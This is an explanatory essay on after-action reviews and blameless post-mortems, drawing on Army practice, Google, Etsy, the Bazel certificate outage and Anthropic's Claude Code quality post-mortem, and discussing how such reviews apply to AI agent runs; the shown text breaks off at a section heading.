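# After-action reviews and blameless post-mortems, and their use for AI agent runs

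## What after-action reviews and post-mortems are for

An after-action review (AAR) is a discussion in which the people who did a piece of work compare what they planned with what happened, and decide what to keep or change. The US Army developed the practice in the 1970s to train its units. A post-mortem is a written account of an incident that gives its effects, timeline and causes, and the changes that follow. Software companies write post-mortems after their websites and services fail. Many of these companies make them "blameless", meaning they ask why an action seemed reasonable at the time and do not punish the person who took it. Many organisations now give long tasks to AI agents, and they need to find out why when a task goes badly.

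An outage of Bazel in December 2025 shows what a review adds to a repair. Bazel is a tool, maintained by a team at Google, that programmers use to turn source code into finished programs. At 07:35 UTC on 26 December, the security certificate for several of Bazel's web addresses expired. Software uses such a certificate to check that a site is genuine. Nearly all Bazel builds fetch something from those addresses, so builds began to fail at once. The outage ended at 20:31, about 13 hours later, when the team got a new certificate working.

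In its post-mortem, Bazel (2026) traced the failure back two months. The certificate had renewed automatically without trouble for more than two years, but renewal required every address on its list to be reachable. On 30 October the team removed an address it no longer used, but the address stayed on the certificate's list. From about 26 November every renewal attempt failed, and nobody received a notification. The team's documentation did not mention that deleting an address meant making a new certificate, and its emergency instructions described a system no longer in use. Many of the people who might have helped were on holiday.

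The new certificate fixed none of that. The next engineer to remove an unused address would have caused the same failure, again weeks later and without warning. So the team set up an automatic check that files a warning when a certificate nears expiry, deleted the obsolete instructions, and made a new certificate a required part of any change to the addresses. The team also admitted in the post-mortem that it had agreed to set up alerts for expiring certificates after an earlier, similar outage, but no one had done it.

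### The terms

The Army's 1993 training circular defined the after-action review (AAR) as a professional discussion, focused on performance standards, in which soldiers "discover for themselves what happened, why it happened", and how to keep their strengths and improve on their weaknesses. Morrison and Meliza (1999) quote that definition in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, their history of the method for the Army. A trainer usually facilitates the discussion. The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013) has the facilitator begin with the plan, because participants need to agree on what it was before they can identify where events departed from it.

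Units hold AARs after exercises whether they went well or badly, while a post-mortem follows a failure. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company learns from failures in its large computer systems, defines a post-mortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what people did to limit or end it, its root causes and the follow-up actions. "Contributing causes" is a safer phrase than "root causes", because an incident seldom has a single cause. Bazel's outage, for example, required both a deleted address and a silent failure, and the holiday made it longer. Soldiers keep most of what they learn from an AAR in memory, whereas engineers write a post-mortem partly for colleagues who weren't there during the incident.

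Researchers use "debrief" as the general word. In *Debriefs*, Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2018) list critiques, huddles, hot-washes and post-mortems as other names for it, and define it as a work meeting in which people discuss a recent event they worked on together and try to learn from it. Debriefs vary in formality. Some fire crews talk informally after every call, even routine ones, while hospital staff reviewing a patient's fall may work through a form with set questions and share the answers across the hospital.

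An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. An agent run is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the end. The model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, permissions, instructions and memory. The transcript is the stored record of the run, including the instructions, the model's output, and every tool call with its result. It may also include a reasoning trace, the text the model writes while working out what to do. The trace may not show everything that drove the model's choice, so a reviewer cannot treat it as a full explanation.

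Suppose an agent had deleted Bazel's unused address. The transcript would show an instruction to clean up, the command, and a reply reporting success. The reasoning trace might show that the agent checked whether anyone still visited the address but did not check the certificate. The harness settings would show why the agent was allowed to make the change without a second person's approval. Much of the raw material for a review would already exist, but there would be no operator who remembered the incident the next morning. Someone could question the same model later, but unless the harness had kept a memory of the run, the model could draw only on the transcript.

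### How an organisation learns

An engineer who causes an outage will probably remember it for years, but that helps the organisation only while the engineer stays. *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, by the organisational learning theorists Argyris and Schon, describes new understanding that is held only in the minds of individual "carriers" and lost when they leave. It lists software companies among the places where this often happens, because their staff come and go so freely. On their account, an organisation has learned when people inquire into a problem on its behalf and the result changes how it works, in records and routines that remain after those people leave. Bazel's new rule about changing addresses would meet this definition, because it would still work if the whole team left.

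Some scholars object that only people can learn, so calling an organisation a learner is a category mistake. Argyris and Schon reply that a group becomes an organisation once it can make decisions together, authorise a member to act in its name, and decide who belongs to it. A person can then investigate on the organisation's behalf, and the outcome can govern colleagues who took no part. Whichever side is right, a review can be judged by whether anything has changed for the next person who does the task.

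Follow-up changes matter more after a review of an agent run than after a review of human work. A human operator improves a little even without a review, but an agent's next run starts from the same model and harness as the last one unless the harness carries over a memory or somebody changes the model, tools, permissions or instructions. If the people in charge understand the transcript perfectly but change nothing, the organisation is as exposed as before.

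Changes also differ in depth. In what Argyris and Schon call single-loop learning, people change their actions, or the assumptions behind them, but keep the organisation's goals and standards. For example, inspectors report a defective product to the production engineers, who change the specification or the method without questioning the standard of quality. In double-loop learning, people change the goal or standard itself. Argyris and Schon give the example of a chemical firm that set up a research division in order to grow. The division developed technologies that the firm could exploit only by moving from intermediate materials into consumer goods, with new marketing and much shorter product cycles. This conflicted with the predictable operations that the managers also valued, and a more efficient division would have made the conflict worse. The managers had to work out how much growth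 and how much predictability they wanted, and why.

Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, uses a thermostat to explain single-loop and double-loop learning. Switching the heat on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is single-loop learning, while a thermostat that could question the setting would be capable of double-loop learning.

By this distinction, the steps Bazel listed for its own team are single-loop, because they serve an unchanged goal of never letting a certificate expire. A double-loop discussion would have covered what the team owes its users, for instance whether a service that nearly every build needs should have an expert on duty through the winter holidays. None of the listed steps addresses that. This isn't necessarily a fault, because single-loop correction is enough when the goal behind it is sound.

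Argyris believed that most organisations suppress the deeper kind of learning without noticing. At one large newspaper he advised, the top managers treated each other as rivals. They insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would fix this. Argyris doubted it but helped them find technical advice. A year later some errors had gone, but the harder ones remained and the new system hid them. The case is good evidence that a technical fix can cover up a dispute about how people work together. But it comes from Argyris's own advisory work and has no comparison group, so we can infer little from it about how often this happens.

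Organisations can also learn things that are false. Argyris and Schon borrow the phrase "superstitious learning" from the organisation theorist James March for cases such as managers crediting a new policy with a rise in profits that a better market caused. Reviews of rare incidents can lead to the same mistake. A team may credit a change with preventing another incident, although the incident might not have recurred anyway. March and a co-author, whom Argyris and Schon cite as Leavitt, add that quarrels over accountability and liability make it harder to draw clear conclusions after rare and costly events.

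Even a true finding is only a lesson observed when someone writes it down. It becomes a lesson learned when it changes what the organisation does. NATO's handbook on the subject (2022) calls a lesson observed a "lesson identified" and reserves "lesson learned" for the written record of an actual change in the behaviour of people, an organisation or a system. CALL, the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, however, has defined a lesson learned as validated knowledge drawn from observing and studying exercises and combat. Sound reports that nobody reads could meet that definition, so NATO's is more useful for judging a review.

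Bazel's forgotten alerts remained a lesson observed until the second outage. The same earlier incident had also produced documentation that was imperfect but greatly helped the people who restored service in December. A review can evidently succeed in some respects and fail in others. The U.S. Army now treats follow-up as part of the review. Its *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), which announces the current AAR manual, describes a chapter on retraining, revised procedures and sharing lessons.

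### Where the two practices came from

During the Second World War, the Army employed historians to document battles. One of them, the former journalist S. L. A. Marshall, went to the Pacific and found that he could not reconstruct the order of events in a fight from official records. He began gathering the participants as soon as the fighting ended and questioning them as a group, leading them through the battle from start to finish. By the end of the war, he and his colleagues had held more than 2,000 of these "interviews after combat" in the European theatre alone, according to Morrison and Meliza.

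In training exercises, by contrast, umpires judged the outcome of a mock assault by eye, considering factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the exercise, the senior umpire gave a "performance critique", announcing the result and lecturing the soldiers on their performance, often harshly. Soldiers resented it, with some reason, because the result rested on opinion. By the early 1970s, both the soldiers and those who lectured them increasingly agreed that the critique did more harm than good.

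The after-action review depended on better evidence than an umpire's impressions. In 1973 the Army Research Institute, which studies behaviour and training, delivered a system for infantry squads in which each soldier wore a number on the helmet and had a telescope on the rifle. To shoot an opponent, a soldier read the number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. The controller's counterpart on the other side then declared the casualty. In early trials, soldiers met of their own accord to discuss this evidence and work out what had happened.

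In the mid-1970s, the U.S. Army Research Institute built the first AAR methods around this system and a later one that included tanks. Participants discussed the sequence of events instead of hearing a lecture that listed their errors. The Institute describes the aim as discussion in an "objective and non-punitive atmosphere". Its studies found that the new training programmes worked, but they did not test the AAR separately from the equipment, so they cannot show how much the discussion contributed.

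The National Training Center, in the California desert, made the AAR prominent. Units began fighting mock battles there in 1982, using lasers that registered hits automatically. The early reviews still followed old habits. The Systems Thinker's *Emergent Learning in Action* describes them as critiques of a unit's performance and reports that they did not produce the results the staff expected.

In the 1980s the Army introduced networked tank simulators that could record almost everything, down to the fuel level and the angle of each gun, but the first version had no tools for summarising the data. A trainer might watch a 15-minute replay to discover that only two of a platoon's four tanks had fired, which a small table would have shown immediately.

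Garvin (2000), in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, described after-action reviews as standard Army procedure and the Army as one of the few organisations to have made this kind of reflection routine. Hospitals, airlines and fire services also adopted debriefs.

Web companies came to the blameless post-mortem by a different route. In 2012 John Allspaw, of the online marketplace Etsy, published an essay on how the company handled outages and mistakes. As Etsy (2013) restated the argument, engineers who expect punishment leave out details, so managers know less about how people really do the work, weaknesses stay hidden, and the next failure becomes more likely. Etsy therefore let engineers give a full account of what they did, saw, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. Allspaw drew on the accident researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel and did not mention the Army.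 Google traces blameless culture to healthcare and avionics. Healthcare connects this history to the Army's, because hospitals had looked to the military and to aviation for the debrief, as Allen and colleagues recount.

Allspaw's 2012 essay gave reasons for blameless post-mortems but no practical directions, so Etsy (2016) wrote a guide for facilitators to provide them. By then other companies had adopted the idea, and Microsoft's training module *Examine blameless retrospective* teaches it in almost the same words as Allspaw. Google credits its post-mortems with fewer outages, but its chapter gives no figures.

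## The US Army's after-action review and its use by firms

Work on an AAR starts before the exercise. The U.S. Army's 2013 guide for leaders divides the process into four stages: planning, preparing, conducting and following up. The Army's summary of the current manual, TC 7-0.1 of February 2025, lists the same stages in the same order. Most research on the method refers to an older document, the 31-page training circular TC 25-20 of 1993.

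### Planning and preparing

Leaders plan a formal review six to eight weeks ahead, when they settle the training plan. They decide which events to review, who will attend, where to meet, and whether they need maps or a model of the terrain. An informal review needs almost no preparation. A squad leader whose squad has just destroyed an enemy observation post can hold one on the spot, using pinecones to represent the soldiers, and the squad can apply what it learns before the exercise ends. The Army allows 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon, an hour for a company and about two hours for a battalion. Everyone in a squad or platoon attends, while larger units may send only their leaders and a few others.

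The review also needs a standard to measure against. The Army publishes one for each task. Garvin's example is hitting a tank moving at 20 miles per hour over uneven ground, from 2,000 yards at night, 80 percent of the time. With a standard that precise, participants have little to argue about. Garvin quotes an experienced facilitator who blamed many failed reviews on bosses who could not say what they wanted but expected to recognise it when they saw it.

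In a formal review, the facilitator is often an observer-controller, an experienced soldier from outside the unit who follows it through the exercise, coaches it and later leads the discussion. Observers note the time and place of what they see so that they can merge their notes afterwards. The Army prefers observers who at least match the rank of the leader they watch, but it puts experience first, so it would choose a staff sergeant who has served as a tank platoon sergeant over a more senior sergeant who has not. At the National Training Center, an exercise for 3,000 to 4,000 people used about 600 observer-controllers, or one for every five to seven participants, a ratio few employers could match.

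### Rules for the discussion

Every review covers the same questions: what the unit was supposed to do, what happened, why it happened, and what the unit should keep or change. Under the Army guidelines that Garvin reports, participants spend a quarter of the time on the plan and the events, a quarter on the causes, and half on what to keep or change in the next attempt. The facilitator can follow the order of events, go through functions such as intelligence and manoeuvre, or pick a few key events if time is short.

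The facilitator begins by telling soldiers that they should speak up if they have something useful to add, that they may disagree respectfully, and that nobody, whatever their rank, has all the answers. Open questions work better than yes-or-no questions, which tend to put people on the defensive. Participants should do up to 75 percent of the talking. When something has gone wrong, the Army advises people to refer to the post ("the platoon leader") rather than name the person. At the end, the facilitator leaves so the unit can talk in private.

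Commanders can easily spoil a review, because soldiers are slow to criticise a plan in front of the officer who made it. Skilled facilitators therefore try to get the commander to admit a mistake early. The leader of a small squad can usually run its review without trouble. In larger units, one officer told Garvin, "the person in charge is intimidating", and most Army experts would have someone with less at stake run the review.

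Garvin also describes a promise to soldiers that nobody will report their admissions to superiors or include them in personnel evaluations. The promise covers mistakes but not concealment, and another officer said that hiding a fact could end a career.

This protection has limits, because the Army also uses AARs to assess how well units perform. According to the U.S. Army's *The Training Management Directorate underneath the Combined Arms Command* (2026), an article on its new training circulars, commanders take the results into training meetings and decide whether to repeat an event. A platoon's superiors therefore learn that it is weak at night driving, even if they don't learn which driver got lost. Whether soldiers trust that individuals will stay unnamed probably depends on how people who spoke frankly in earlier reviews were treated.

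### Agreeing on the facts

At the National Training Center, instruments removed most disputes about what happened, which can otherwise take up a whole review. The lasers that registered hits also logged when and where each weapon fired, and processors on the vehicles tracked their positions. Cameras filmed troop movements, and audio tapes recorded the timing and content of radio messages. If a platoon leader remembers arriving on time but the position log shows that the platoon was late, the unit can settle the question quickly and discuss why.

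Records also show soldiers what they could not have seen. Someone "killed" early in a battle may know only that a shot came from the trees. The soldiers who played the enemy can explain what they saw and intended, and the data can show how seemingly unrelated events were connected. Morrison and Meliza describe a timeline display for tank simulators that could show many long halts on the way to an attack, which would explain why a unit reached its position late. Trainers wanted such displays within 10 to 20 minutes of the end of an exercise. An early system regularly missed that limit because it could not prepare displays while collecting data.

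Outside the training centres, units often have to reconstruct events from memory alone. They pool their accounts in a process that Garvin compares to majority rule, so the Army wants the review held on the same day, with as many of the key participants as possible. Even with a complete record, participants still have much to work out in discussion, because a log can show that a tank stopped for nine minutes but not that its commander had misread the map.

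### One platoon exercise, question by question

*Improved Tactical Engagement Simulation Training Techniques* (Bosley, Onoszko and colleagues, 1979) includes a practice exercise for people learning to lead AARs. The exercise provides the orders, a casualty log and an account from each participant for a fictional battle, which is enough to work through all the AAR questions.

*What was supposed to happen?* A platoon with two tanks was to advance along a road towards a junction. Once past a line of woods, the tanks and a missile launcher were to keep watch while the rifle squads moved forward in armoured carriers. The defenders were to cover the road.

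*What happened?* At 13:24 one of the tanks left the woods, and a minute later a defending missile team hit it from about 1,000 metres. At 13:27 the attackers' artillery destroyed the missile team. At about 13:30 three attackers left their carrier behind a hill and went over the hilltop to look around, and a machine gun killed them.

The tank's commander refuses to believe he was hit, insisting that he was not out of the trees long enough for anyone to fire and guide a missile. But the controller riding with him recorded about a minute between leaving the woods and the hit, and the missile gunner can say where the tank was when he fired. The facilitator can present both facts and move on. The log also has gaps. For instance, nobody confirmed a later hit because one controller's radio failed. The facilitator has to sort out such problems with the controllers before the soldiers arrive.

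*Why did it happen?* One of the dead riflemen says his team leader told them to find out what was on the other side of the hill, and "I guess we found out!" That is true, but it gives the platoon nothing to work on. The team leader's answer is more useful. He thinks they broke cover as they came over the top, and he had assumed that no enemy was within range. The machine gunner adds that he was in the woods watching the road when the men came over the hill.

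A good facilitator would now return to the plan and ask who was covering the team. One tank was already out of action, and the other did not destroy the machine-gun crew's carrier until 13:40, ten minutes too late. So the men may have died partly because the platoon kept moving after losing half its tanks, a cause that was hard to see from the hill.

*What should the platoon keep or change?* The artillery observer's success deserves as much attention as the deaths. He had chosen likely targets in advance, saw the missile team fire and move off, and guessed where it would set up next. A controller dismissed this as "a fishing expedition". The platoon should go on choosing targets this way unless the controller is right that the success was luck. Garvin notes that units find success harder to diagnose than failure, because a unit that meets its standard leaves few clues as to why.

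Bosley and colleagues leave the trainee to draw the lesson from the hill, but the evidence would support a rule that no team crosses a hilltop until its squad leader has confirmed by radio that a tank can cover the far side. That would be a better conclusion than "be more careful." The Army also has units decide who will make each change. Here the platoon leader could add the rule to the unit's procedures and rehearse it in the next exercise.

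### Following up

The Army tells leaders not to put off retraining. If there is no time to repeat a task in the same exercise, leaders must schedule the retraining for later and make sure the soldiers know they have not yet met the standard. If a written procedure is at fault, leaders revise it and check in later training that the unit follows the new version. TC 7-0.1 also covers "lane training", in which a unit repeats a task until it is proficient, with a review after each attempt.

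Frequent reviews let a unit try out its explanations. In Haiti in the 1990s, soldiers collecting guns from suspected rebel strongholds had little success at first. In a review, they noticed that local people feared the military police's dogs, so they put the dogs in front at the next town. After another review, a unit put a woman in command, because the soldiers had met no women on their searches and hoped that some might help. After a third, they searched house to house instead of confronting people in the street. Garvin reports better results each time. The changes may not fully explain the improvement, since the soldiers were also gaining practice and moving on to different towns. But reviewing throughout the deployment, rather than once at the end, let them soon see whether an idea seemed to work.

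### A study of forty reviews

Reviews depend heavily on the facilitator, so the Army wanted to know how well facilitators did the job. Staff who ran exercises at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, asked for an independent study of platoon and company reviews. *After Action Reviews* (Salter and Klein, 2007) reports the results. Researchers studied 34 reviews on videotape and attended six in person, comparing them with the steps in TC 25-20. They also interviewed observer-controllers and observed their training.

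Most facilitators knew the steps and clearly wanted to help. The best asked probing questions and waited through silences. In one review, the unit discussed a weapon that a soldier had fired by accident. The obvious explanation was that the safety catch was off, but when the facilitator asked what they had learned, it came out that the soldier had had very little training on that weapon. The platoon leader promised to train everyone on all the platoon's weapons.

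Discussions also went better when the lowest-ranking soldiers spoke first. The drivers and gunners all had ideas, and their leaders could then confirm or reject those ideas and say what they planned to fix. When leaders spoke first, junior soldiers found little left to add. Having two facilitators also helped, provided each felt free to interrupt the other.

The most common fault was lecturing. Many facilitators brought prepared slides and felt they had to get through them all. One asked whether the unit had taken any detainees, was told it had not, and discussed detainee operations anyway. Another pressed an inspection checklist on soldiers who told him they already had their own. Some answered their own questions when nobody spoke, or kept turning to the platoon leader until everyone else gave up on contributing. Senior facilitators had the same difficulties as novices.

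The training may have been part of the cause. New observer-controllers got one 80-minute class on AARs, with 74 slides that included warnings not to lecture.

Salter and Klein do not say how many of the forty reviews went badly. They described general tendencies because the same review often had both very good and poor passages, which cancelled out in any score. They did not choose which tapes they received, and they did not test whether units with better reviews performed better afterwards. Older counts that they cite show similar tendencies. A 1987 analysis of six taped reviews found 1,959 comments and only 354 questions, and more soldiers joined in where the leader asked more questions. In a 1997 analysis, only a quarter of the reviews had high levels of participation. Bosley and colleagues warned in 1979 that leaders without guidance would fall back on the old critique. Many leaders still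 did so in 2006, although they had plenty of guidance by then.

Facilitators had no standard way of getting feedback on their own work before Salter and Klein suggested that senior staff drop in on reviews unannounced for five or ten minutes and tell the facilitator how they did. Salter and Klein also drew up a rating scale covering 23 aspects of a review, from the choice of site to how the facilitator responds to soldiers' comments.

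### What happened when firms copied it

Former Army leaders brought the AAR to companies they joined as staff or board members. According to The Systems Thinker, Shell Oil was an early adopter in the mid-1990s, when the retired general Gordon Sullivan was on its board.

The most persuasive success stories come from repeated work. Steve Danckert, of the wine retailer Geerlings & Wade, treated opening 16 warehouses as opening one warehouse 16 times. The first, in Texas, took six weeks. After an AAR, the next, in North Carolina, took two. Some of that gain would probably have come without the review, because people usually do a job faster the second time. There is also no comparison with a firm that held no reviews. At Harley-Davidson's Kansas City plant, a manager held an AAR after each trial build of a new model, so the team could correct its assumptions before the next build.

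Other firms kept the Army's practice of holding reviews at successive levels. Parry, Pires and Sparkes Guber, in *Action Review Cycle and the After Action Review Meeting*, describe how Green Mountain Coffee Roasters reviewed two linked projects, the expansion of a distribution centre and an equipment purchase. The reviews moved up through the three levels of staff who planned and did the work, much as Army reviews move up from platoon to company to battalion.

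Darling, Parry and Moore (2005), in *Learning in the Thick of It*, concluded that firms' AARs identify past mistakes but rarely improve later performance. They found that scrapped projects, poor investments and failed safety measures kept recurring at most companies. Their model for companies was the Army brigade that plays the enemy in training exercises. Its soldiers learn and adjust during the battle.

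They also studied a public agency that ran dozens of similar projects at once. At the end of each project, the agency asked the team leader to fill in a questionnaire about methods, training, communication and planning. The projects lasted for years, so memories had faded by then. The few replies were "often sweepingly positive—and utterly useless", according to a passage reproduced in Fingerprint for Success' *Give feedback with confidence and ease*. The agency had an even better chance to learn than Danckert did, since one team's discovery in March could have helped another team in April, but it lost that chance by waiting until each project was over.

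Todd Henshaw, a former director of military leadership at West Point, quotes the systems scientist Peter Senge's complaint that "people reduce the living practice of AARs to a sterile technique". The meeting is the easiest part of the Army's method to copy. Salter and Klein, adapting earlier work by Darling and Parry, describe the typical corporate review as a single meeting after a failure or a stressful project, in which everyone goes over the whole process and produces a report with recommendations. The Army instead plans its reviews in advance, holds them in small groups throughout the work, and has the participants carry out the resulting plan themselves.

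Those meetings were productive in large part because Army units had agreed standards, trained observers, recorded evidence and another battle coming, often the next day. A firm finishing a two-year project may have none of these. Its team is about to break up, and other people may run the next similar project. Garvin adds that groups outside the Army often start diagnosing problems before they agree on what they had set out to do or what happened.

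Some professions are still advised to hold a review after each project. *After action reviews* (Simpson, 2025), guidance for the American Institute of Architects, recommends that firms circulate a memo after the review and perhaps post it on a shared drive. Reviewing project by project makes some sense for buildings, which take years and are rarely identical, but it helps the next project only if someone reads the memo. Power Construction, a building contractor, brings the firms on a large project together for workshops at the beginning, middle and end, so they can apply what they learn to the building they are still working on.

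The Systems Thinker warns against holding AARs mainly to fill a database for other people, because teams that get nothing out of the reviews soon stop holding them. It advises firms to hold at least four or five linked reviews before judging the method. It gives no data to support this number, and an advocate could use the rule to dismiss any disappointing trial as too short. Still, people in an AAR are expected to talk frankly about their boss's behaviour, and few will do that at the first meeting.

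## How engineering organisations write a blameless post-mortem

Google decides in advance which incidents need a post-mortem, so nobody has to argue about it after an outage. Teams have some freedom to change the criteria, but the usual triggers are downtime or poor service that users notice, any data loss, an engineer having to undo a release or redirect traffic, a repair that takes too long, and a monitoring failure that left people to find the problem themselves. Anyone with a stake in the service can also ask for one. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* uses a looser test, which is whether a significant incident had an outcome that surprised people. That test could include an odd incident that met none of Google's criteria, but a team used to its outages might never hold a post-mortem.

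### From draft to circulation

Google teaches the post-mortem format using one of its own outages. The company keeps racks of machines in other firms' data centres to speed up its service to users. When it retires a rack, a program wipes the disks. Once, the program wiped a rack but failed before finishing the rest of the job, so engineers ran it again. The list of machines to wipe was now empty because the first run had wiped them all, and the software treated an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it had wiped every machine of this kind in the world. Few users noticed, because Google's main data centres took over the traffic, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

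Google compares a bad post-mortem of this outage with the real one. The bad version blames one engineer alone, criticises others by name and complains of "careless ignorance". One proposed remedy is to "make humans less error-prone". The only number given is the length of the outage. The glossary is blank, so a reader from another team could hardly follow the document.

In the real version, the team defined its terms, gave traffic levels and other measurements with links to the data, and traced the outage to gaps in the design of several systems. It gave each action item an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that somebody can check, such as an alert when more than a set share of machines goes out of service. The team circulated the document within a week of closing the incident, while people still remembered the details. Three years later a similar fault took some of the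 racks out of service, and Google credits the earlier changes with making the second incident much smaller. This is Google's own judgement, but it is more specific than the company's general claim that post-mortems reduce outages.

Besides the impact, causes and repairs, the template has sections for a timeline, what went well, what went badly and where the team got lucky. Software fills in some fields, including the timeline and the name of the person who led the response. Senior engineers then review the draft to check whether the team saved the key data, assessed the full impact, went deep enough into the causes and gave the repairs the right priority. After that, the team removes anything that could identify a user and shares the document with every colleague who might learn from it.

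Etsy puts more emphasis on the meeting. LeadDev's *5 takeaways from running 50 postmortems* (2024), by a former Etsy facilitator, recommends a half-hour session before the meeting in which the people most involved check the timeline and clear up jargon. The facilitator once had to interrupt a post-mortem to ask what "bird" referred to.

The two companies also differ over the purpose of a post-mortem. Google considers one without action items ineffective. Etsy wants people to learn before they decide on fixes, because teams often arrive with an explanation already settled. Code for America, a non-profit that works on software for public services, sided with Etsy after one of its staff attended a session led by Allspaw. Its *From Accident to Investment* describes how people now note ideas for repairs as they come up but decide on them at a later session, once they have had time to think. This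 is a sensible compromise if the later session takes place, but planned follow-up doesn't always happen, as when Bazel's team agreed to set up alerts and never did.

### Three faults in Claude Code

In early 2026, programmers began complaining that Claude Code had got worse. Claude Code is a harness that Anthropic sells for writing software with its Claude models. On 23 April the company published a post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three separate changes.

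| Introduced | Change | Purpose | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default for how long the model reasons | Shorter waits | 7 April |
| 26 March | Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Quicker, cheaper return to a session | 10 April |
| 16 April | Instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | Less wordy output | 20 April |

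According to the timeline, the problem was hard to see because each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, patchy decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the reported problems.

Anthropic describes the impact in little detail by Google's standard. It lists the products and models affected but not the number of users or sessions. Its only measurement of harm is a 3% drop on one evaluation, which it found by removing lines from the instructions one at a time to see what each did.

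The account of causes is much better, especially for the second change. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so on later turns it can see why it made an edit or ran a command. The new code was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour away. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself.

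The bug got past human reviewers, automated reviewers, several kinds of test and Anthropic's own staff, who use the product daily. It appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments also hid it. One was a display change that suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A reviewer who stopped at "a programmer made a mistake" would have missed most of the reasons the bug escaped detection and was hard to diagnose.

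Anthropic then tried its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug with the newer Opus 4.7 but missed it with Opus 4.6. Few teams test a remedy against the failure that prompted it, and more should. This test is limited evidence, though, because it covered only one bug, which the engineers already knew about.

Anthropic lists users' specific, reproducible examples among the things that went well. Its promises include having "a larger share" of staff use the public version of the product, which an outsider could not check. It also commits clearly to running a broad set of tests whenever anyone edits the standing instructions. The public document gives no owners or deadlines, though Anthropic may have assigned them internally. It also names no employees, and Anthropic's comment on the first change, "This was the wrong tradeoff", criticises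 the decision without blaming a person.

InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter who doubted Anthropic's explanation, suspecting that the company had cleared old reasoning to save itself money and was using "latency" (delay) as an excuse. Anthropic's wording leaves the question open, because its summary gives delay as the reason and its longer explanation mentions the cost to users. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) objects that users waited seven weeks for an explanation. Anthropic published promptly after the incident ended, three days after the last repair, but its customers measured the wait from when the problems began.

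Anthropic had a similar problem seven months earlier. In September 2025 it published a post-mortem of three infrastructure bugs that had made Claude's answers worse. Five days before that, it had announced on its status page that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025). Those problems also looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The bugs in the two incidents were different, but they were hard to notice in much the same way. Google advises teams to investigate further when a failure resembles an earlier one, and to ask whether they chose the right action items the first time.

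### Why leave blame out

In a 2012 essay, which he later reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, Allspaw argues against what Sidney Dekker calls the "Bad Apple Theory". The theory is that careless individuals cause failures, so a company becomes safer by dismissing, retraining or frightening them. Allspaw replies that fear stops engineers from talking about what they did, so the conditions that led to one engineer's mistake remain in place for the next.

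He adds an argument about deterrence from Erik Hollnagel, who says people have accidents because they believe that the bad outcome is impossible, that it has no connection with what they are doing, or that the intended result is worth the risk. A threat of punishment can do little about the first two beliefs, since nobody takes extra care over a danger they don't think exists. It might affect the third, so the argument for blamelessness is weakest there.

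In the post announcing its guide for facilitators, Etsy tells a story adapted from the notes of a real post-mortem. An engineer, "Phil", has caused a nine-minute outage. He apologises to the meeting and says he wasn't paying attention, and the others are ready to write "engineer error" and get back to work. The facilitator instead asks him to go through what he did. Two colleagues had approved his change, and he had waited for the automatic tests and looked at the results page. He opens that page on the large screen and reads the number of failed tests as zero. A colleague says it was eight. Most people in the room had also seen a zero, because the page used small italic type with a slash through each zero, and an eight looked almost the same.

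Punishing or dismissing Phil would have left that page unchanged, and most of his colleagues would have made the same mistake. In the safety literature that Allspaw draws on, Phil's apology is a "first story", in which human error is the cause of the failure. In the "second story", the error results from weaknesses in the organisation and still needs explaining.

An advocate's best anecdote is not much of a test, however. Better evidence that fear silences people comes from hospitals.

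### Drug errors on eight hospital units

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, set out to show that well-led hospital units make fewer drug errors. Her 1996 paper, summarised in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, covered eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, counting those that harmed patients and those that could have. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units.

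Contrary to what Edmondson expected, units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching highly had more detected errors. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Ratings of the unit's working relationships had the same correlation with detected errors. Either good managers caused more mistakes, or their staff were more willing to reveal them.

Edmondson had two ways to tell these apart. First, she divided the errors by how the investigators learned of them. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only because someone had volunteered the information, but only 0.31 with errors that also turned up in the charts, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with eight units. If well-coached nurses really had made more mistakes, the charts should have shown a similar pattern. Second, a researcher who knew neither the error rates nor the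 survey answers observed each unit and ranked them by openness. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place.

The interviews suggest why. Harvard Magazine quotes a nurse from a punitive unit who, after a mistake, felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the more open units, managers discussed their own mistakes with staff.

Edmondson's study is good support for the first step in Allspaw's argument, that fear hides errors. It does not establish the last step, that openness leads to fewer failures, because Edmondson could not separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed. Eight units is also a small sample, and the survey question that asked directly whether staff held mistakes against each other had a weaker correlation (0.44), which was not statistically significant. An organisation's incident count may well rise when it becomes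 more open, so a low count is poor evidence of safety. Google's advice not to stigmatise a team that produces many post-mortems makes sense for the same reason.

### Hindsight and "should have"

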